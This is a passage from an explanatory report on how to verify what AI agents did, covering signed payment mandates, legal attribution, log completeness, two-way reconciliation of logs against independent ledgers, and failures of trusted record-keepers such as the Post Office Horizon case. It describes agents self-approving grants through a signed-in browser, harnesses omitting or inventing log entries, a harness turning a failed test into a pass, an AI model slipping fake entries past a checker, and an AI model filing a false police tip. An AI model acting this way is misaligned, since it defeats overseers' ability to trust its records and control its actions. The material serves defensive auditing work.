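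One grant from the director can cover a listed batch of payments, as in the March case. Zhao and colleagues prefer scoped batches because people who have to confirm every action may start approving without reading. The bank or a gateway can stop an unapproved payment if it checks the grant before acting, whereas an auditor can only report the payment afterward.

### Buying six chairs with signed mandates

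The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, applies these ideas to shopping by using signed statements called mandates to record what a buyer has authorized. The steps below follow version 0.1. The protocol is still developing, so anyone checking a real purchase needs to know which version the shop used.

Suppose an office manager asks a shopping agent to buy six chairs, and she is available to approve the purchase.

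1. The agent finds chairs at €140 each and asks the shop for a cart. With €30 for delivery, the total is €870.
2. The shop signs the cart, which lists the goods, the price and the time when the offer expires. This is the cart mandate. The signature commits the shop to these terms, so the agent can't invent a lower price.
3. The manager sees the cart on her own device and approves it. The device signs hashes of the cart and the payment details with a key that the agent can't use.
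4. The payment details form a separate payment mandate, which the card network and the bank that issued the card can see. It indicates that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.
5. The card issuer approves the payment, refuses it or asks the manager for a further check.

If the agent changes six chairs to sixty after the manager approves, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The check doesn't catch a poor choice of chair that the manager approved without looking closely. In a later dispute, the mandates are good evidence of what the shop offered and what the manager's device signed.

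Buyers who don't want to wait for the agent can sign an intent mandate in advance. The manager might authorize "six grey office chairs for at most €900, by 31 October". Version 0.1 describes such mandates but concentrates on card purchases where the buyer is present. Intent mandates are more open to dispute. If the agent buys six grey kneeling stools for €890, the signed text shows what she asked for but not whether a kneeling stool counts as an office chair. The shop can reduce its risk by requiring her to confirm the final cart.

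The mandates cover only the steps before the card payment, so the company still needs to check the card statement and confirm that the chairs arrived to learn whether the purchase was completed.

### Whose act it is in law

The law can often determine who is bound by an agent's act without identifying the agent. In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and its section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure worked. In the official comment's example, a company programs its computer to order goods when stock runs low, and the order is treated as the company's own.

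Section 14 adds that two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A company whose agent orders six chairs therefore can't escape the contract merely because nobody read the order.

Section 9 doesn't make every order sent from a company's account the company's act. If a thief steals the bookkeeper's password and orders chairs from a shop, the shop can offer the successful login as evidence that the order was genuine, and the company can answer with evidence of the theft. Other rules, such as those on agency and negligence, may then decide who bears the loss. A record that links the order to one session of one agent would help both sides.

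Article 7 of UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) deals with attribution more directly. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. For the supplier's invoice, the most natural reading is that this person is the company, even if a vendor runs the agent. Like the UNCITRAL text on acknowledgments, the Model Law has no force until a country enacts it.

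Article 8 covers some cases in which an agent does something unexpected. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party can't rely on an action if the person to whom the law attributes it could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. Suppose the office manager's agent orders 6,000 chairs. A shop that has sold the company six chairs a year for a decade should probably suspect a mistake, but a wholesaler that knows nothing about the company might have no reason to, and the order might then stand.

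The US Act has a narrower rule on errors. Section 10 sometimes lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program undo the transaction, provided the program gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. This protects a person who types 60 instead of 6 on a shop's website, but not a company whose own agent makes the same error.

Both texts mainly cover commercial transactions, and neither settles who should be held responsible for a false police tip. A company that is bound by an order its agent placed against instructions may have a claim against the vendor that runs the agent. To pursue that claim, the company would need records of both the order and the instruction forbidding it.

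### Shared accounts and stolen credentials

Every proposal above depends on matching a credential to whoever used it, which a shared account prevents. That is why the auditor of the March emails couldn't tell who had sent the fourth one. Zhao and colleagues suggest having the gateway record which client program sent each message. A company can go further by giving each agent its own login and each session its own token. If a bank refuses to issue logins for programs, the company could at least reserve one login for the agent and forbid staff to use it.

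Stolen credentials are harder to deal with because the records look valid. The proof about approvals assumes that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. A thief with the finance director's password can make that assumption false, and so can the agent itself. If the agent controls a browser in which she is already signed in, it may be able to open the authorization server's page and approve its own grant, which the server would record as a valid approval under her name.

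The director should therefore approve payments on a device that the agent can't operate, such as her phone, using a key that never leaves the device. Tokens that expire after a few minutes also limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, but they don't help if the thief or the agent can keep requesting new ones.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

A shopping agent might use a second agent to compare prices and a third to pay. The bank then deals only with the third, which may belong to a company the office manager has never heard of. Zhao and colleagues leave the question of who is responsible in such chains to future work.

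*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard from 2020, already provides part of what is needed to link a record to an agent and its authority. It lets a program swap one token for another when it passes on a task. The new token can name the person the program is acting for, the program itself, and the earlier programs in the chain. But the standard treats those earlier programs as information only, so a service deciding whether to allow a request should consider only the person and the current program.

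For a payment, the checker would also want to check that no step passed on more authority than it received. If the manager allows her agent to spend €900, the agent might allow the next one to spend €870 at a single shop. A token for €2,000 further down the chain would be a sign that something had gone wrong, but the checker can see this only if she has the limits from every step. If an agent in the middle uses its own account instead of passing on a token, the bank's records will show that agent as the customer, and only the agent's log will link the payment to the manager.

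### What identification costs in privacy

The name and contact fields on the Philadelphia tip form were optional, which let an AI model submit a false tip without giving a name. Requiring a verified identity for every tip would have exposed the model at once, but it might also have kept away some witnesses who were afraid to give their names.

If an agent shows the same ID to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, those organisations could combine their records and learn a great deal about its principal. To prevent this, the agent could use a different ID with each organisation, and only the issuer would be able to connect them. After an incident, a court or an investigator could ask the issuer to reveal the principal. The issuer would still be able to track the principal, though, because it would hold a list of everything the agent had visited.

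Detailed approval records have the same drawback. A grant is better evidence if it names the recipient and the attachment, but it also lets anyone who reads the authorization server's log see who is writing to which lawyer. Zhao and colleagues would keep only the fields the decision rule needs and limit who can read them and for how long. Identifying an attachment by its hash, as in the March case, also reveals less to someone browsing the log.

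### Identity is not effect

Suppose each of the 20 visa applications had carried a signed ID for the Claude session that sent it, a delegation credential from a real traveller, and a grant she had approved on her own phone. The State Department would have known which agent had applied, for whom and with what permission. But the applications would still have been incomplete, and nobody would have received a visa.

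## Finding actions that are missing from the records

The State Department had all 20 visa applications on file, even though it didn't know an agent had sent them. A company that checks its own agent may have incomplete records, because it sees only those that the agent or its vendor hands over. Suppose the agent made 40 payments in October, one of them to a fraudster, and the vendor supplies signed receipts for only the other 39. Every signature is valid and every receipt is accurate, yet a reader would conclude that the agent made 39 payments, all of them correct.

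A vendor might leave out a receipt deliberately, or an export might skip items with errors. Either way, the company can't find the missing payment by studying the 39 receipts more closely, so it needs some other reason to expect a fortieth.

### What an agent's own log can't establish

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this point, for claims that every action of some kind met a policy. Their model makes four assumptions:

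- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval for a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
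- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The central lemma concerns two worlds, w₁ and w₂:

If records(w₁) = records(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both.

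The proof uses the same argument as the earlier examples of the director's click on "approve" and the identical clicks at the three companies. The same records must get the same verdict, so either definite verdict would be wrong in one of the worlds.

An auditor who reads only the agent's log can't return "supported" for the claim that every external email had a valid grant, because the agent may have left an email out. If the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants, its log lists a and b. The log would be the same if the agent had also sent c without a grant and left it out. So a company whose agent did nothing wrong can't prove it with the agent's log alone.

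One corollary is that if the agent could always have committed one more violation without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, no sound rule can return "supported", however long the log or careful the auditor. Another is that protecting a log's integrity doesn't make it complete. Signatures and hash chains can't reveal that c is missing, even if an outside party keeps a copy of the log's latest hash. The agent never entered c in the log, so the signed entries and the hash are the same in both worlds.

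### Why contradicting a claim takes less

If the auditor can also read the mail gateway's log, they can tell the two worlds apart, because the gateway recorded c. As with tx-23 in the March case, that entry and a complete grant log with no grant for c are enough to contradict the claim, even if other records are missing.

Evidence supports the claim that an agent committed no violation only if that evidence would have revealed one. An email gateway's log meets this standard only if no email can bypass the gateway, so an auditor who has the log should still check whether the agent had another way to send email, such as a webmail account open in its browser.

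Some of the model's assumptions can fail in practice; for example, agents do report actions they never took. Allowing for this only adds possible worlds, so any claim that was impossible to support remains so. But a contradiction should rest on an action in an independent record, because the agent's log might describe an email the agent never sent.

Independent writers of records also make mistakes, and if one exception is enough to establish a violation, even rare mistakes can lead to false reports. Suppose an authorization server loses one approval in every 1,000 at random, and the agent sends 2,000 emails, each properly approved. The chance that at least one approval is missing from the server's log is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An auditor who assumed the log was complete would probably report a violation that never happened. If a single email among thousands has no logged approval,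 the auditor should check the server for a fault before blaming the agent.

### Matching two sets of records in both directions

Auditors distinguish occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. A checker can test both by comparing the agent's log with an independent record in each direction, which is called two-way reconciliation. Suppose an agent's payment log and the bank's ledger for one week contain these entries:

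| Agent's log | Bank's ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 212, €1,200 | Reference 212, €1,200 | Match |
| Invoice 215, €480 | Reference 215, €480 | Match |
| Invoice 219, €950 | Reference 219, €590 | The amounts differ |
| Invoice 220, €310 | No entry | In the log only |
| No entry | No reference, €670 | In the ledger only |

Both columns add up to €2,940, so a checker who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong.

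Looking for each log entry in the ledger tests occurrence, and shows that the €310 for invoice 220 is missing from the ledger. The bank may have rejected the order or be waiting for a second approver, or the agent may have paid from another account or never sent the order. Looking for each ledger entry in the log tests completeness, and shows that the €670 payment was not logged. The agent may have made this payment, or another agent or a person using the same login may have made it. The €950 that became €590 looks like a typing error, but only the invoice can show which figure is right.

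Each ledger entry should match only one log entry. Otherwise, if the agent logged two payments of €480 and the bank made only one, both log entries would match the same debit and the failed payment would go unnoticed. Unique references make one-to-one matching easier to enforce.

One account's ledger doesn't show payments from another, so the company should list every account, card and mailbox the agent can use and find an independent record for each. If it can't find one, it can withdraw the agent's access or accept that it can't verify claims about "every payment".

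### How well readers and ledgers detect missing entries

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two-way reconciliation on coding agents. An agent's harness both carries out the model's tool calls and writes the log. The researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, eight based on real incidents and six from an existing benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 on three of the harnesses.

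They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the software itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that. A language model made these judgments. A second model also found no framework that met the test, but no person checked this particular finding.

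The researchers tested what a hash chain adds by attaching one to a harness and making the harness falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified every time, because the harness computed it from the false log. Zhao and colleagues cite this result to show that integrity doesn't imply completeness, although only the 14 omissions are direct evidence for this.

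Careful readers did little better. The researchers copied 115 logs and deleted, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers then judged whether each log was genuine, without seeing the two versions side by side.

| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Genuine logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
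| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The models had trouble detecting omissions even when asked directly whether a log was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. The logs still helped the three models diagnose programming faults, which they identified correctly in 74% to 91% of runs with a log, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code.

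The models also had to label the passages they relied on, and each claimed outside corroboration more often than the passages' actual authorship justified, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A company shouldn't rely on a log's reader, human or AI, to sense which parts are trustworthy.

Dai and colleagues then had their test environment keep a second record outside the harness. This ledger covered every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions and detected all 28 falsified logs. On the GPT-5.5 runs, for which the researchers fixed the rules before any log existed, it detected 64 of 66 alterations. It found no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 unaltered logs, but found missing entries in 15 of them.

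Those entries really were missing. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Nobody had tampered with these logs, and a reader would have seen nothing wrong with them.

The results of the comparison depend heavily on which differences the checker excuses. In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness logged but never sent back to the model. A company that reconciles payments must likewise decide whether to excuse differences caused by bank fees or by payments that the bank posts a day late.

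The researchers also gave an AI model full access to the rules and had it try to get invented entries past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the rules let two log entries match the same ledger entry. A one-line fix prevented this but caused two false alarms in 21 genuine logs from one harness.

Two further experiments tested whether the second writer was accurate. In one, the ledger matched the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs byte for byte. In the other, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the ledger accurately recorded messages that contained a false result. The ledger's list of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because the test program had returned an exit status that meant failure.

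These were short programming tasks on computers the researchers controlled. When an agent pays an invoice, a ledger on the agent's computer can show only the request and the bank's reply, so the checker still needs the bank's ledger.

### Listing the expected records in advance

An auditor without an independent record can still detect some omissions if someone listed the expected actions beforehand. Zhu and Chang tested this in *ClaimReceipt* (2026) with 30 simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers. Before any model ran, they signed a list of the 30 sales and had an outside service timestamp it. Each sale then produced a signed receipt, linked to the previous receipt in a hash chain.

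When given all 30 receipts, the checking program confirmed that the set was complete. The researchers then withheld the last receipt. The remaining 29 still formed a valid chain, but the program returned "inconclusive coverage" because the list contained a sale with no receipt. It did not report the gap as proof of wrongdoing.

In a second test, they supplied all the receipts but withheld the private details behind them, such as how much each buyer was willing to pay. The set was still complete, but the program could no longer verify claims about profit. The evidence lacked a second property, which Zhu and Chang call sufficiency. Evidence is sufficient for a claim if no two possible histories leave the same evidence but differ on whether the claim is true. This is the reverse of the condition in Zhao and colleagues' lemma.

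The receipts added only 0.021% to the time the models needed and took up only 9.9 kilobytes per sale. But the protection is limited, because the list would have shown no gap if the operator had arranged a thirty-first sale outside the system. One operator also held all the keys, including those for signing the list and the receipts.

A company could give its agent a list of 30 approved invoices and require it to report an outcome for each. That would reveal any invoice the agent had skipped or failed to report on. The company would have to check the bank's ledger to find a payment that was not on the list.

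### What signed logs do secure

A signed log is still worth having, because it limits what someone can change later. A hash chain exposes a change to an entry in the middle, since the later hashes no longer match, but it doesn't expose entries removed from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. An operator that controls both the log and the checking program can also rewrite entries and recompute all the hashes that follow.

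The remedy is for someone else to keep the latest hash and the number of entries. Suppose the vendor sends both to the company every evening. If a payment logged on Wednesday leads to a complaint on Friday, the vendor can't remove the entry without the company noticing. The vendor could have hidden the payment only by leaving it out of the log on Wednesday, before anyone complained.

Such logs also add little delay. In a test reported in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a program that checked every tool call before it ran and kept a signed, hash-chained log added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

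### Current frameworks, standards and laws

*Auditable Agents*, by several of the researchers behind the March email case, lists five things an auditor needs: a record of the actions, their context, enough detail to check them against a policy, a way to trace responsibility, and protection against tampering. The framework is useful for identifying which details a log should contain. For example, if a policy requires approval but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can use the log to check compliance, however many events it records.

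The paper by Nian and colleagues is weaker on missing actions. One of its measures is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. If a log lists 39 payments, this share is 100% if the agent made 39 and 97.5% if it made 40, and the log can't show which. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure for phases such as retries and approvals similarly can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. Their scale for tamper protection runs from "none" to "signed", but even a signed log can omit a payment.

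ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was still a final draft in September 2026. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft, which covers normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Logs should include errors, retries and fallbacks, which would help with gaps like SWE-agent's. The summary mentions third parties only as possible readers of the log, and mentions no requirement for them to keep their own records.

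Article 12 of the EU's AI Act has the same gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system's logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't name an independent party to write the logs. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. The law therefore preserves the audited party's account, and a provider could delete it once that period ends, before a contract dispute begins.

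These duties don't apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) shows that they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. An amendment, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. Many agents that pay invoices or send emails may never count as high-risk.

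*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that Article 12 logs should also capture how people and AI systems divide their work, because failures often come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. More detail could settle claims that can't be decided now, but it won't reveal an event that the operator left out entirely. Zhao and colleagues suggest guidance under which each operator would name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

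### The privacy cost of a second writer

Adding a second writer creates another place from which private information can leak. The ledger in *Hearsay* contained every message between the harness and the model, which in a real company could include medical details or salary negotiations. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger also took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, although the researchers say 1.08 times would have been enough.

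Most reconciliations need much less. To match payments, the company needs the amount, recipient, date and reference, but not the conversation in which someone asked the agent to pay.

Hashing a sensitive field doesn't protect it when there are few possible values. There are only a million possible amounts between €0.01 and €10,000, so anyone with a laptop could hash them all and find the match. Zhu and Chang avoid this by combining each private value with a secret random number in a keyed hash. An auditor who receives both the value and the number can check them against the hash, while others learn nothing useful from it.

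## When the record-keeper is wrong

When a company compares an agent's log with the bank's ledger, it treats the ledger as the standard. If the agent logs a payment of €310 and the ledger has no matching entry, the company will suspect the agent first. That is usually sensible, because banks take care over their ledgers and have little reason to hide a small payment. But a trusted ledger can be wrong for years, and people wrongly accused because of it may have no way to prove the error. The best-documented case comes from the British Post Office and involves people rather than AI agents.

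### What the Horizon accounts showed

The Post Office runs most of its branches through subpostmasters, self-employed people who keep the branch accounts and are responsible for the money. From 1999 they used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Staff entered each transaction at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the total was below Horizon's figure, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay it.

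A shortfall could mean theft, a mistake at the counter, or an error in Horizon's figure. The subpostmaster could recount the cash, but she couldn't check how Horizon had calculated its figure.

In *Bates v Post Office*, a claim by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court examined the Horizon software. Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that the original version was far from robust, and that the version introduced in 2010 was better but still had many faults that could produce false shortfalls. One fault is named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, where a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash in 2015. The screen didn't move on, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records showed that the branch had received £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing.

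The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In the original system, an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. Until 2015, the logs of this privileged access showed when staff had logged on and off but not what they had changed, so nobody could tell from the logs whether a particular account had been altered.

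According to Lloyd in *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and more than 900 of the prosecutions ended in convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of these in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024. Lloyd reports that victims had received more than £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026.

Horizon's records were independent of the subpostmasters, who controlled neither the software nor the data. But the Post Office held the ledger, claimed the missing money and brought most of the prosecutions. According to the law firm Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), errors had appeared as early as 1996, and the Post Office "just noted the profit" when the numbers didn't add up. So a checker should ask whether the agent could have changed a record, and also what the record-keeper stands to gain from it.

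Even a very accurate ledger can make many innocent people look guilty. Suppose a system miscalculates the cash for one branch in 10,000 each month. With 12,000 branches, it produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 14 subpostmasters a year also steal, about half of the people with unexplained shortfalls are innocent, even though the system is right 99.99% of the time. A company that investigates only the payments missing from its bank's ledger faces the same problem, because those are the cases where a bank error is most likely.

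### The presumption that a computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it unnecessary and hard to comply with. Courts have since applied a common law presumption that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

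Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that defendants can rebut the presumption only with evidence they are unlikely to get without access to the system. The subpostmasters had their printouts, but Fujitsu had the Known Error Log, in which its engineers described faults and how to work around them. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log during the Bates litigation.

Restoring the old rule might not be enough. In November 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, referred a third conviction involving Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting software, to the Court of Appeal. *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes how Narinder Aujla, a subpostmaster in Dudley, began to see discrepancies about a year after the software arrived. He made up the small ones with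 his own money. When they grew, the Post Office helpline told him to roll the losses over to the next week, and the total increased each time he did. He served a prison sentence for theft and repaid £10,000.

Aujla was tried in March 1998, when section 69 was still in force. It isn't clear how the court applied it in his case, but in general a certificate from someone responsible for the computer could satisfy it. The signer might not have known about the faults. Consultants working for another subpostmaster's solicitors had reported several in 1997, and users wouldn't necessarily have noticed them.

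The presumption still appears to be the law in November 2026. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence on the subject closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a replacement in the House of Lords, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her amendment would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if:

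- nobody challenged it;
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it; or
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, and said that the detail would now be in court rules and guidance for prosecutors. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the impression that the minister would use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made changes to those rules in June, in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026). Most of the changes took effect on 5 October, but they leave the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

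The main argument for the presumption is that computers produce evidence in so many cases that proving each computer reliable could cause long delays. Chakrabarti's amendment would largely avoid these delays, because most bank statements would go unchallenged. Lord Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules abroad. In France, for example, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. He observed that criminal cases in those countries had not ground to a halt.

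But a right to challenge computer evidence is of limited use to someone who can't inspect the computer. In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

On its face, the presumption covers an AI agent's own log as well as the records of banks and post offices, so an operator could produce the log in court and leave the other side to find any fault in it. Lord Arbuthnot also asked for a review of civil procedure, which would govern most disputes over an agent's payments.

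### Registers that check and registers that file

The Horizon ledger was wrong because of faults in the system that kept it. A register can also be wrong because its keeper records false information that someone else filed. How often this happens depends on what the keeper checks.

HM Land Registry examines the documents behind a change of owner, although it can miss a good forgery. Companies House, the UK's register of companies, used to check much less. The registrar generally had to accept any document that was complete and in the right form, and Companies House warned users that it did not verify the contents.

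In 2013 businessman Kevin Brewer registered a company called John Vincent Cable Services Ltd and listed Vince Cable, the minister then responsible for Companies House, as a director without Cable's knowledge. In 2016 he did much the same to other politicians with a second company. Brewer said he wanted to expose the lack of checks. Companies House prosecuted him. He pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000. Companies House described the case as the first successful prosecution of its kind in the UK.

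The 2013 entry brought the company into existence, but it was only evidence of who ran it, and Cable had never agreed to do so. A checker could have relied on the register to confirm that the company existed, but not to find out who was behind it.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar a duty to promote the accuracy of the register, and Companies House has introduced new checks in stages.

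| Register and date | What the keeper checks | What an entry is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Companies House before March 2024 | Whether the document is complete and in the right form | That someone filed it, and when |
| Companies House from March 2024 | Also whether information looks false or inconsistent, with powers to query, reject or remove it | The same, with fewer obvious falsehoods |
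| Companies House from 18 November 2025 | Also the identity of new directors and of the people who control companies | That a newly registered director is a real person who has passed an identity check |
| HM Land Registry | The documents supporting a change of owner | Who the legal owner is, unless a court or the registrar later alters the entry |

Directors already in post on 18 November 2025 had to verify their identity over the following year, when their company filed its annual confirmation statement. A checker should find out when a director was verified, because an appointment from 2019 may have gone onto the register without any identity check.

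Someone who passes the check receives a personal code to use in company filings. If the system had existed in 2013, Brewer would have needed Cable's code or a convincing way to impersonate him. But the check doesn't establish that a director runs the company or that its accounts are accurate. People can also lend their codes or have them stolen. Suppose an accountancy firm gives its agent all its clients' codes to file with. The agent could then appoint the wrong client as a director, and the entry would show a real person with a verified identity.

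### Four ways a record-keeper fails

Brewer exploited a limited duty to check. A record-keeper can also make its own errors. It can be captured, so that it serves one side in the dispute its record is supposed to settle, or compromised, when someone uses stolen or excessive access to change its records.

| Failure | Example | Sign to look for | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Horizon counts one cash delivery four times | Unrelated users report similar discrepancies | Access to error logs |
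| Capture | The Post Office keeps the ledger and claims the shortfall | Unexplained differences favour the keeper, and it won't investigate them | An appeal to a body that the keeper doesn't control |
| Compromise | A thief alters a bank's local records | The record differs from an earlier copy or from another institution's record | A second source |
| Limited duty to check | Companies House registers Cable as a director | The keeper disclaims accuracy, or accepts filings without examining them | Liability for false filings, and a way to correct them |

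Users often can't see the signs of error by themselves. Many subpostmasters recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the same problem. A company whose bank ledger repeatedly disagrees with its agent's log should therefore ask other customers whether they have had similar discrepancies, and ask the bank about known faults, recent software changes and manual corrections to the account. If the bank won't answer and no other evidence exists, the company should hesitate to treat the agent's claim as contradicted.

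Courts have faulty software too. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations that HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts in England and Wales, had covered up a bug that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost. An article published by the Bar Council says the failure affected over 600 cases. The courts service has said it found no evidence that the bug affected the outcome of any case. That may be correct, but an outside review would be more credible because the service was judging the consequences of its own fault.

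A second source is particularly useful when someone has compromised an institution's records, because a thief who controls one institution's records seldom controls another's. In February 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, stealing $81 million from the central bank's account there. The security company BAE Systems analysed malware that appeared to come from the attack and found that it could delete transfers from the local database and alter the bank's printed confirmations. Staff who checked only their own records could have missed the theft, but the New York Fed had separate records of the transfers.

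A correction process has to remove the error or at least stop it from spreading. The helpline's advice to Aujla only carried his shortfall into the next week. The US system for registering lenders' claims on a borrower's property has a similar weakness. If someone files a false claim, the person named in it can add a statement disputing it, but under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code that statement does not affect the original filing's legal force. Removing the false claim from the record may take a court order.

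### Why copies of one record count once

Checkers feel more confident when several records agree. Suppose three records each have a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. If two of them are exact copies of the third, the chance is still 1%. In general, n independent records that each have probability r of being wrong are all wrong with probability rⁿ, but adding faithful copies of a single record leaves the probability at r.

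*Sebry v Companies House* (2015) shows how much damage copies of a wrong record can do. In February 2009 Companies House received a court order to wind up (close down) Taylor & Son Ltd, an insolvent company. It recorded the order against Taylor & Sons Ltd, a solvent engineering business in Cardiff that was more than a century old. Companies House corrected the register within days, but it had already passed the information to credit reference agencies. Suppliers and lenders lost confidence, and the business went into administration about two months later.

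A supplier who checked the register and two credit reports during those few days would have found three matching records, all based on one clerk's mistake. The court order would have been a better second source, because it named the right company.

The High Court held that Companies House owed the misidentified company a duty of care, so the company could seek compensation. The judge limited the duty to the registrar's own mistakes in making the entry and did not extend it to checking the accuracy of other people's filings. Someone harmed by a false filing like Brewer's would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

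To count its sources, the company should trace each record back to whoever first observed the event. Suppose it has the bank's ledger, an accounting dashboard that imports the ledger, a monthly report from the dashboard and an email from the supplier. The first three count as one source. The email counts as a second if the supplier checked her own bank account. If she only looked at the payment notice the agent had sent her, her confirmation repeats the agent's claim. An identical spelling mistake or rounding error in two records is good evidence that one came from the other.

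Copies can still reveal later changes to a record, but not mistakes that were there from the start.

### What happens when agents file in bulk

A reasonable reply to these worries is that institutions have always worked with imperfect registers. They presume that an entry is correct, let people produce evidence against it, and sometimes compensate those who lose money, as the Land Registry compensated the lender whose charge was forged. For a €40 payment, trusting the ledger and accepting an occasional loss is cheaper than auditing the bank's software.

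The reply works as long as mistakes are rare enough to correct one by one, and the people affected notice them and can get the evidence they need. In the Horizon case, they couldn't get that evidence. Agents could also produce too many mistakes to correct individually. Suppose a register receives 2,000 filings a day, one in 400 is false, and its staff can resolve five disputes a day, which is just about enough to keep up. If agents raise the volume to 200,000 a day and the error rate stays the same, there are 500 false filings a day, and the backlog grows by 495 a day. Software can reject a filing with an impossible date, but deciding whether someone agreed to become a director usually requires evidence from the people involved.

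Agents' errors are also less likely to be independent. A clerk who misreads a company number makes one bad filing, whereas an agent with the wrong number in its template might make 10,000 before anyone notices. A compensation fund that can cover scattered losses may struggle to cover them if they all arrive in the same week.

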